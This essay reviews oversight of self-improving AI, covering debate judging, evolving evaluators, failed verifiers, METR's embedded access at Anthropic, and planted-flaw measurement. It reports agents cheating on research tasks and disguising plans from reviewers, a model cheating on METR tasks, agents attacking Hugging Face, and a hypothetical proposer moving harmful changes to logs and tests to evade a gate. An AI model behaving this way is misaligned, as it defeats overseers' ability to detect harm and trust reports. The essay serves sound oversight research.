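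Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single model arguing for one assigned answer made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). These results support the claim that opposing arguments help people correct false beliefs. But the judges were still wrong on 42% of the questions after the debate, when guessing would be wrong on 50%. When the researchers asked about a related question instead, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which was not statistically significant.

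Weighted voting in groups raised human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, which supports one of Irving and colleagues' suggestions. But none of the group methods significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges, even with more judges. In groups of similar AI judges, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than incorrect ones, while in diverse groups the pattern reversed. In *SLMJury* (2026), no discussion among small AI judges beat the strongest member working alone.

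Replacing the person with a weaker AI judge produced mixed results. After debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not quite statistically significant. Both started far above the human judges, so they were more accurate overall even where debate did not help. Carro and colleagues used models that had not been trained to win these debates, so the study does not show how well people would judge debaters that had learned what persuades them.

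## Should the evaluator stay fixed or improve with the system?

The people at the base of an oversight chain stay much the same while the systems they judge become more capable. A fixed automatic evaluator has the same problem. Once most candidates pass, it no longer separates good ones from better ones, and the proposer has many rounds in which to find its errors. But if the evaluator changes with the system, its standard can drift away from what the overseers care about.

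*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid both problems by letting evaluators improve during the search while testing them against a fixed set of human judgements.

### The case for an evaluator that improves

In a blog post about the system, Iacob and colleagues argue that a self-improving agent cannot improve beyond what its test can measure. The loop keeps whatever scores higher, so the agent is like a student who studies for one exam and stops after getting full marks. In their long runs with a fixed evaluator, progress stalled because the candidates all scored about the same. Training a better evaluator once would only delay the stall, since the agents would outgrow that one too.

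In one of their experiments, an AI writer produced scientific papers for a fixed AI reviewer, which agreed with human decisions on about 78% of labelled papers. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the writer's papers in the validation set, so its verdicts could no longer guide the search.

Iacob and colleagues also acknowledge the opposite danger, that "improvement" loses its meaning if the target drifts. They therefore argue that known answers must remain part of the standard.

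### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine works

The system builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine and searches through an archive of workspaces. Each workspace contains agents that do a task, evaluators that judge the results, and a "meta-agent" that edits the workspace. The code that runs the search and records the scores stays outside and fixed. For paper writing, a search proceeds as follows:

1. The search freezes one reviewer. Until the next checkpoint, that reviewer judges every paper.
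2. A meta-agent edits a copy of a promising workspace. It may change the writer, the reviewer or itself.
3. The search tests the new reviewers on an *anchor*, a fixed set of papers with known human decisions to accept or reject. The new reviewers do not yet affect the writers' scores.
4. At a checkpoint, the search compares the frozen reviewer with its challengers on the anchor. The best one takes over, and a tie keeps the current reviewer.
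5. After a replacement, the search erases every score that depended on the old reviewer. It judges an old workspace again only when it returns to it.

The checkpoints become rarer as the search goes on. If they come after evaluations 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, a run of 12,288 evaluations has 14 checkpoints, and the amount of repeated judging never exceeds twice the number of evaluations. If the reviewer changed after every evaluation, repeated judging could instead grow with the square of the number of evaluations.

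The comparison on the anchor uses a cautious estimate of accuracy. The score of a reviewer with *S* correct and *F* incorrect decisions is the 5th percentile of Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *F*), the distribution of its possible accuracy given those results. A reviewer that is right on 9 of 10 papers scores about 0.64, while one that is right on 45 of 50 scores about 0.80, although both are right 90% of the time. This makes it harder for a challenger to win through a short run of luck.

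Iacob and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within *η* of the reviewer's exact score on the anchor, replacing the reviewer can lower that score by at most 2*η*. The guarantee covers only the anchor, so a reviewer could keep its score there while getting worse at judging papers unlike those in the anchor.

### What the experiments found

The table compares the best agents from the new system with those from a similar search whose evaluators stayed fixed.

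| Task | Measure | Fixed evaluators | Improving evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks (DeepSWE) | Held-out tasks solved | 21 of 28 | 23 of 28 |
| Programming exercises (Polyglot) | Held-out tasks solved | 116 of 166 | 119 of 166 |
| Scientific papers | Average acceptance by four AI reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Olympiad proofs | Average mark out of 7 from three AI graders | 3.73 | 4.33 |

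The coding results are the most trustworthy because they come from executable tests, but the differences are only two and three tasks. The gains on papers and proofs are larger, but no human expert judged the work. The best writer and prover also used several times as much computation as their fixed-evaluator counterparts. With similar computation, the improved writer still had 38.8% of its papers accepted, while the prover showed no gain.

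One of the three proof graders had evolved alongside the winning prover. Without that grader, the prover's average mark was 4.03, slightly below the 4.08 of a hand-designed prover but above the 3.60 from the search with fixed evaluators. A system judged partly by an evaluator from its own search can score higher than it would with only independent evaluators.

In the paper experiments, a reviewer from the search with fixed evaluators agreed with human decisions on 88% of held-out papers, but it accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. The anchor contained only human-written papers, so it could not detect this fault, which lay outside the area that the overseers checked.

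Iacob and colleagues responded by changing how they scored reviewers. Each time a new reviewer replaced an old one, the search collected the AI-written papers that the old one had accepted. Half of a new reviewer's score then came from accepting good papers in the anchor, a quarter from rejecting poor papers in the anchor, and a quarter from rejecting the collected papers. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human-written papers and about 30% of AI-written ones.

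The new reviewer agreed with human decisions less often, 80% of the time, and nobody had established that the papers it learned to reject were bad. Equal acceptance rates are correct only if the two groups of papers are equally good. The reviewer may have gone from too lenient to too harsh, and the experiment provides no way to tell this from a real correction.

It is also uncertain how much the moving standard improved the evaluators. When grading proofs, the full system's grader matched human marks exactly 67.3% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a grader from a search with a fixed scoring evaluator. The difference was well within the margin of error.

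### The case for a separately governed judge

*Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a review of self-improving robots, proposes a stricter division of roles. One part of a robot's improvement procedure edits the robot's prompts, skills and code, another trains its models, and a verifier decides which changes to keep. All three may change. The verifier judges changes to the first two, but a judge outside the procedure decides on changes to the verifier, so no part that can change both proposes and approves a revision of itself.

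The outside judge consists of tasks and a scoring rule that the robot can't read, train on or modify. Zhou and colleagues accept that someone must extend it as the robot takes on new tasks. Old and new scores then measure different things, so the researchers recommend either retesting earlier versions of the robot or comparing all versions on a fixed subset of tasks.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine follows part of this advice, since the meta-agent cannot edit the anchor or the rule for replacing reviewers. But its evaluators are much less separate from the agents they judge. In the two coding searches, 83% and 90% of the accepted code changes affected parts that the coder and reviewer shared. Iacob and colleagues consider this an advantage because one edit can improve both, but a faulty edit can also damage both. The coder and reviewer also already run on the same language model.

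An evaluator's mistakes do more harm when the system acts in the physical world. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, note that even an automatic check of whether a robot has grasped an object can miss what its sensors do not register. Training may then reinforce the faulty action, and if that action breaks an object, restoring the old software will not repair it.

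### A fixed verifier that was usually wrong

Keeping an evaluator fixed also keeps its errors. *MedForge-RSI* (2026), which describes a self-improving detector of faked medical images, reports a five-character bug in the code that scored proposed changes. The bug let every proposal pass for a full batch of runs, and the project's main evaluation did not reveal it because it used different code. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, a platform's language-model gate gave the same verdict every time in 9 of 37 settings without reporting an error.

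*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer-lasting case, in which language models wrote programs to control robots and saved useful code and notes for later tasks. In one simulated experiment, the agents practised without instructions or an outside judge, so they had to build their own success detectors.

In one run, an agent using Claude Opus 5 built a verifier for placing objects and calibrated it on 16 attempts. The three failures among them involved no movement, so the sample could not show whether the verifier would recognise an object moved to the wrong place. The verifier later declared 699 attempts successful, and 91% of those verdicts were wrong. Its verdict also determined when the robot stopped, and 637 attempts ended without another try at grasping the object. The agent saved the verdict in its memory as a fact, and it carried over to every later session.

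This run succeeded on 4.6% of the final tests, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two runs with the same setup but without that verifier. Some of the difference may be due to chance, because repeated runs elsewhere in the study differed by as much as 20.9 points. The 91% error rate is more direct evidence that the verifier had failed.

The verifier failed because the agent kept using it in new situations and nothing required anyone to check it again. The verifier itself never changed, so an evaluator built by the system can be unreliable even if the system never modifies it.

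An independent evaluator can also give misleading results when the system chooses which situations are judged. Wang and colleagues used an external evaluator on real robots and ended practice after ten successes in a row. Six practice runs reached that point, but only one of the resulting programs succeeded in all ten scenes that a human operator had set up, and two succeeded in only four.

The agents had reset the scenes themselves during practice and rarely created difficult ones. In a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block into position, only 10 of Opus's 64 practice attempts required turning the block by more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the 10 test scenes. The evaluator was separate from the agent and stayed the same, but the practice scenes gave it few chances to detect the program's failures.

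### AI agents as alignment researchers

Who controls the evaluator matters especially when AI systems help train their own successors. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this kind of work at Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 develop methods for training small language models to reduce ten unwanted behaviours, including deception and giving in to a user's false beliefs. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours and shared their results.

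People set the score. For each behaviour, the researchers chose three to five public benchmarks and measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method closed:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method with fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 would have an ordinary average of 0.6 but an overall score of 0. A separate test disqualified methods that clearly reduced general ability.

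A separate program loaded each trained model and calculated the score, and the agents never saw the test examples. Before training could begin, a monitor read the agent's code to check for forbidden data or help from a stronger model. A second monitor checked that the agent's written description matched the code. The first monitor also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared blind spots with the agents it checked.

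The top-scoring method for each of the ten behaviours also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents did not know about. The selected methods kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly did better in Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated conversations. These results make it unlikely that the agents only learned to satisfy the visible benchmarks. Optimising against only one benchmark did not produce a result that carried over to others.

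Chen and colleagues expected some cheating, citing earlier 2026 work by Wen and others on automated researchers. After the runs, a monitor searched the agents' full records, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones. Opus confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation might raise its score. Other agents imitated a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Only one flagged method reached the top three in its group, and none became a reported result.

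The 2.4% figure includes only detected cheating, so the true rate may be higher. Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that one that tried harder might tamper with the scoring or select favourable runs.

In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best resulting model scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Because Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, the audit was no longer an independent test, as it had been in the main experiment.

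Public benchmarks exist only for problems that people already know how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research lacks such benchmarks. That research could produce results that look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues accept this limit. They also say that people need to adapt the benchmarks as models become more capable, so the fixed score in their study would eventually need replacing.

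### Checkpoints, anchors and human approval

Replacing the evaluator only at set checkpoints keeps scores comparable between checkpoints and leaves fewer new evaluators to examine. It does not prevent drift by itself, because each new evaluator could be slightly worse than the last. A check outside the search still has to show that each replacement is better.

A set of human labels can provide that evidence. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that improves the instructions and code used to generate verifiers for agent tasks. Either a model or the researchers propose each edit, and an automatic check rejects any that mention a particular task or benchmark. The system keeps an edit only if the resulting verifiers agree more closely with official labels on separate validation tasks. Only 4 of 32 rounds produced an edit that passed.

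A small anchor cannot measure small changes reliably. The reviewers that agreed with 88% and 84% of human decisions differed by four papers out of 100. If their errors were independent, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size would require about 1,200 papers. Reusing the anchor at every checkpoint also lets the search gradually adapt to it, as with any reused test. New labels also have to cover new kinds of work, as the AI-written papers showed.

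Evaluator changes that no existing label tests could require human approval. Pu and colleagues argue that revisions to a system's behavioural requirements need authorisation, and the same rule could apply to its evaluators. Approving only those changes might be manageable, because at the usual settings of the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a run of 12,288 evaluations produces about 280 versions of the workspace but only 14 opportunities to replace a given evaluator.

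Approving a replacement evaluator could still be difficult, because it would include all the changes to shared code accumulated in its workspace. A person could read its instructions in a few minutes and miss a change elsewhere that altered its verdicts. None of these experiments tested how well people would make such decisions.

Requiring approval for changes would also have done little about the robot verifier after its first session, because it didn't change after that. Someone had to check its verdicts while it was in use. Because 91% of the successes it reported were false, a person who checked two of them at random would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one error.

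## Do outside evaluators inside AI companies have enough access and authority?

Anyone with access to the robot could have checked two of its verifier's verdicts, but an outsider needs confidential records to check how an AI company develops its models, and the company decides whether to share them. In 2026, Anthropic gave this kind of access to staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, under two separate arrangements. One was a study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The other was a team of *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors with staff-like access.

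### The loop at the scale of a company

At an AI company, the self-improving system consists of models and staff. Models write code, run experiments and help analyse the results. The changes that staff accept go into the next model, which then helps build the one after it.

Most figures on how much AI contributes to its own development come from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May and that code per engineer was eight times the earlier level. Anthropic adds that the second figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the figures were unaudited and appeared days after Anthropic filed to go public.

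In September, Anthropic published a measure that covered research as well as code. The company estimated that Claude, under human supervision, "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the models may have shared blind spots with the system they rated.

OpenAI also relies on its own measurements. It announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work. Its next goal is to build an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

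### METR's estimate

In a study from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff interviewed about 15 people at Anthropic and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, internal surveys, and forecasts for a future model. They published their findings on 5 November.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR calls this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most, but not all, of the staff who worked on the study held this view.

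The estimate is based mainly on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The table compares estimates of how much faster that score has been rising since October 2025.

| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data, with other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
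| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | 1.7 |

According to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the confidence interval covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing that assumption alone produces the range in the second row. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure it got when it included other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

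METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. If Anthropic used to make one unit of progress a year and now makes two, AI would be responsible for about 0.8 of the additional unit. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks other factors played a large role in late 2025, but it could not separate them cleanly. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

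Staff gave much higher figures for their own work, estimating in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for a training run, and many of the additional experiments may lead nowhere. METR also heard that AI was mainly assisting researchers, with only early signs of it doing important work autonomously.

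The estimate measures the speed of the loop on tasks with checkable answers, but not *U*, the number of harmful changes that go undetected. If the new models contain as many undetected faults per unit of progress as before, doubling the speed would double the number of such faults per year. That rate could also rise or fall, and METR did not measure it.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the study. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the removed material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

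METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It reported no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study as it received more detailed information. Readers cannot see that information or judge whether METR's final view was right.

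Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that an exact account of what was driving the acceleration was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He also promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis, including how the company measured up to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing risks from its models.

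McCandlish's argument is plausible, since a list of the methods that doubled a company's rate of progress would be useful to any competitor. But it is an argument against publishing the evidence, and it does not rule out showing the same evidence to a second outside team under a duty of confidentiality. thezvi goes further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and supports having the US Congress subpoena the full report.

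### From trusting Anthropic to trusting METR

Before the study, the public depended on Anthropic for both the data and their interpretation. The public now has METR's interpretation, but the data still come from Anthropic. METR worked from records and interviews, and according to Brinsa it neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. In this respect it was much like a transcript judge, although its staff could question the people who produced the records.

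Readers therefore have to trust that METR weighed the hidden evidence well. METR wrote that the public must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but this only partly confirms them, because he had access to much of the same evidence and works for the company under study.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports provide better grounds for trust. Anthropic argues in these reports that the danger from its current models is low. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's chapter on automated research and agreed that the risk was very low, but did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and the survey was too small and too coarse to provide much information about overall risk. METR would probably have disagreed with the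 conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests.

The August report let METR compare Anthropic's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR used the private figures to calculate an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

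The difference between 1.97 and "not yet 2" is small, but it matters if a company's commitments depend on a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Access made this comparison possible, because the public report alone did not contain enough information.

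These cases show that METR is willing to disagree with Anthropic publicly. But nobody outside has checked METR's reading of the redacted evidence, so we don't know how often it misses something. A second team could check it, but like a second AI judge, that team would add most if its methods and assumptions differed from those of the first.

### The embedded evaluators

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in an essay of 12 September 2026 to bring independent evaluators into the company. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team this access. McCandlish has stressed that this arrangement is separate from the acceleration study, which began earlier.

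| | Acceleration study | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| METR staff | Equivalent of about 2.5 full-time people | Six people |
| Subject | How much AI speeds up research | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
| Access | Data that Anthropic supplied, and about 15 interviews | Company computers, office space and internal tools |
| Off limits | Particularly sensitive topics and some individual requests | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture |
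| What Anthropic may redact | Any non-public information | Information in narrow categories set in advance |

The embedded team has roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic as telling employees that they can share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. This could help with a basic problem of the earlier arrangement, which was that METR had to know what to ask for. An evaluator who can search internal systems and talk to staff informally may find problems that would not have appeared in any prepared set of documents.

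Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, conducts narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. An intermediate level of access will give evaluators more information than SecureBio gets and let them publish without approval.

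These terms followed a dispute in which Anthropic and OpenAI, fearing leaks of trade secrets, sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters article carried by CNA. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

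How much the narrower redaction right will help depends on what the categories contain. In its announcement, Anthropic gives information about compute and training as an example of what it considers commercially sensitive. If the categories include this information, METR could see the evidence and still be unable to publish the kind of detail that was removed from the acceleration study. Excluding model architecture could also hide changes that affect oversight. For example, a new architecture might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would make monitors that read its written reasoning less informative. The evaluators might notice this change in the monitors but be unable to examine the architecture that caused it.

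### The power to stop something

Published accounts of the embedded arrangement describe rights to see, question and publish, but no right to halt a training run, delay a release or reject a change to a monitoring system. The embedded team can therefore evaluate but has no power to block decisions, so it lacks the last of the five kinds of independence.

The comparison with bank examiners is weakest on authority. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can impose requirements on the bank, whereas METR can only publish its findings and try to persuade Anthropic, other companies or a government to act. Publication can still have an effect. After METR criticised the February Risk Report, it expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines they had discussed. But METR published its review in May, and the revision would correct a document about a model that Anthropic had already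 released.

A veto would also have drawbacks. An evaluator that could stop a release would wrongly block some releases and wrongly approve others, and the company would have a stronger reason to limit what the evaluator saw. The evaluator might also find it harder to criticise a decision it had approved. Powers short of a veto could avoid some of these problems. A company could agree to wait a fixed number of days after a serious written objection, or to require its board to answer the objection before a release. Such rules would have to specify what happens to a model that staff are already using inside the company, much as an automatic gate needs a rule for what runs after a rejection.

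### Access without a usable measurement

Even an evaluator with full access and the power to block would need a reliable measurement. METR often measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026 it measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some of the tasks. The time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating.

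The figures range from about a day and a half of work to almost seven working weeks. Counting a cheating attempt as a success credits the model with something it did not do, but counting it as a failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. More access to the model would not settle which treatment is right, because that depends on what the overseers want to know. A company deciding whether a model can do legitimate research needs a different score from one deciding how much damage the model could do by breaking rules.

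METR did not consider any of these figures robust. If Anthropic or OpenAI had promised to pause at a horizon of, say, 40 hours, the same runs would have put GPT-5.6 Sol above or below the limit depending on which figure was used.

Ordinary benchmarks have a related weakness. Anthropic's August Risk Report acknowledged that its most concrete task-based tests were beginning to "saturate", or stop capturing further gains in ability, as Benzinga (2026) reported. METR noted the same trend in the benchmarks behind the AECI. An outside evaluator could therefore see all of Anthropic's results and still miss an improvement that none of the tests can measure.

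### OpenAI and other companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought (the reasoning that models write before they answer) for METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* reproduces METR's account of the terms, under which each company could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version, but none had editorial control.

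OpenAI has also promised to embed outside evaluators, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. It has already let METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spend three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood on and before 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting systems in use, but METR has not verified this. Without the right to test fixes, an evaluator has to take the company's word that they work.

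Internal monitoring visibly failed that month. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

### Voluntary promises and legal duties

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. They pledged to adopt internal controls, work with an external auditor or evaluator and assign responsibility to a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so a company could go back on its public pledge and deny its auditor access without breaking the law.

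As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and a developer with a certificate would gain a defence against some lawsuits. This would give developers a reason to seek outside review, but also to prefer a lenient certifier. AB 1405, another California bill introduced that year, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Registration could help outsiders decide whether to trust an auditor whose evidence they cannot see.

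An effective legal duty would have to specify matters that companies now decide, including who chooses the evaluator, which records the evaluator can demand, and who may read the unredacted findings. A duty to hire an auditor would not by itself specify any of these. For example, Anthropic could satisfy such a duty with either of its two arrangements with METR, although they differ greatly in what METR may publish.

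### Capacity

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some areas unreviewed. The acceleration study was smaller still, with two and a half full-time people working for 11 weeks, or about half a year of one person's work.

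Six people can review a random sample instead of reading everything. If one in 100 internal decisions contained a serious fault that a reviewer could recognise, a random sample of about 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. This calculation holds only if the team draws the sample itself from a complete list, so that the company can neither choose the cases nor withhold the most sensitive ones. Random sampling is unlikely to catch a single rare event, such as one change that disables a log. For that, the evaluators would do better to concentrate on the few systems that all the other checks depend on.

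A larger team would create more opportunities for leaks. METR (2026) described two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets will be an attractive target, so the companies' caution is at least partly justified.

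### Dependence

Anthropic chose METR, decides what METR can see and could decline to renew the arrangement. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from Anthropic, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free in the acceleration study. METR used them mostly to analyse data, so some of its analysis probably relied on the models of the company it was studying.

METR disclosed two other pressures. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had reached no conclusion about this division and could report only that the check was dropped.

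In reply, Anthropic can point to its conditions that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR's published criticisms are also evidence against the suspicion that it tells Anthropic what it wants to hear. But METR still has access. If a company quietly chose a more agreeable evaluator after a harsh review, the public might see only favourable reports. Requiring companies to disclose every refused request and every ended arrangement would make this easier to notice. Having a funder or public body assign evaluators would go further, because an evaluator's next job would no longer depend on the company it had just assessed.

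### Speed

On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic's models as of 15 July, 16 weeks earlier, may have crossed an early warning threshold. By then, Anthropic had trained at least two more models that it had not released, according to The Indian Express. If METR is right that the pace of progress has doubled, those 16 weeks brought as much improvement as 32 weeks would have before October 2025.

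An embedded team could shorten this delay because it does not have to renegotiate access for each study. It would be most useful if it started work when a model becomes available to most employees, rather than at public release, because the model can help build its successor from then on. But earlier access only helps if the team can reach a conclusion in time. The acceleration study took 11 weeks even with extensive help from Anthropic's staff, and the evaluators have no announced right to delay the next training run until they finish.

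## What evidence would show that the gap has shrunk?

Suppose METR's embedded team had all the access and time it wanted, and Anthropic asked whether a new check had made its development loop safer. To answer, the team would have to estimate *U*, the number of undetected harmful changes, with and without the check, because the check's own record would not be enough.

### An invented example

A hypothetical self-improving system proposes 1,000 harmful changes during a long run: 600 to program code, 200 to stored notes, and 200 to the logs and tests its overseers rely on. The existing checks miss 40% of the changes to code and 30% of the changes in each of the other two groups, so 240 + 60 + 60 = 360, or 36%, go undetected.

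The overseers then add a gate that reads code, which cuts the miss rate for harmful code changes to 5%. If harmful changes are distributed as before, only 15% go undetected. But because harmful code now rarely passes, the proposer may learn to put most of its harmful changes in the notes, logs and tests instead.

| | Missed in code | Missed in notes | Missed in logs and tests | Total undetected |
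|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 240 of 600 | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 360 (36%) |
| Gate, same places | 30 of 600 | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 150 (15%) |
| Gate, changes shift | 5 of 100 | 135 of 450 | 135 of 450 | 275 (27.5%) |

The gate still helps after the shift, but it provides only 40% of the benefit that the overseers would expect from its miss rate. More harmful changes would go undetected than with no gate, 365 in total, if the overseers trusted the gate and read everything else less carefully, so that the other miss rates rose from 30% to 40%.

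The gate's record would show none of this. The code checks catch 95% of harmful changes with or without the shift, but the shift reduces the number they catch from 570 to 95. Overseers might take that drop as a sign that the proposer had become safer.

### What a fair comparison needs

Someone therefore has to measure harm in all three places, using evidence that does not come from the gate. *Planted flaws*, known faults that the overseers insert on purpose, can give the miss rate in each place. But miss rates alone would not be enough, because they are identical in the two rows with the gate. The overseers also need to know where harmful changes occur, which they can estimate from the ones they catch. If the checks catch *c* harmful changes in one place and miss a share *m* of the flaws planted there, then

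estimated undetected changes = *c* × *m* / (1 − *m*)

After the shift, the checks catch 315 harmful changes in the notes, so they miss an estimated 315 × 0.3 / 0.7 = 135. The formula doesn't work for a check that catches nothing, because there may have been no harmful changes to catch or the check may not work.

Both runs also need the same number of proposals. If the run with the gate continued until it had accepted as many changes as the other run, it would make more proposals, and 31% more harmful proposals would cancel the remaining benefit. In Guo and colleagues' pilot, once every condition had the same number of proposals, rollback accounted for most of the sealed gate's advantage.

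A gate that rejects everything would bring *U* to zero, so the overseers should also plant known improvements and count how many the gate rejects. They also have to run the loop long enough for the proposer to adapt, because a trial of only the first few rounds might show the fall to 15% but end before the shift. If safeguards overlap, the final audit has to include tests with one of them removed.

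The trial should also be large enough to allow for relocation. Each run needs about 64 harmful changes to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 36% to 15% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 36% to 27.5% takes about 470, so a trial planned around the hoped-for fall to 15% would be about seven times too small to detect the smaller fall reliably.

### How much planted flaws can prove

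If an evaluator misses a share *m* of flaws, its chance of catching all *n* planted flaws is (1 − *m*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on the miss rate:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

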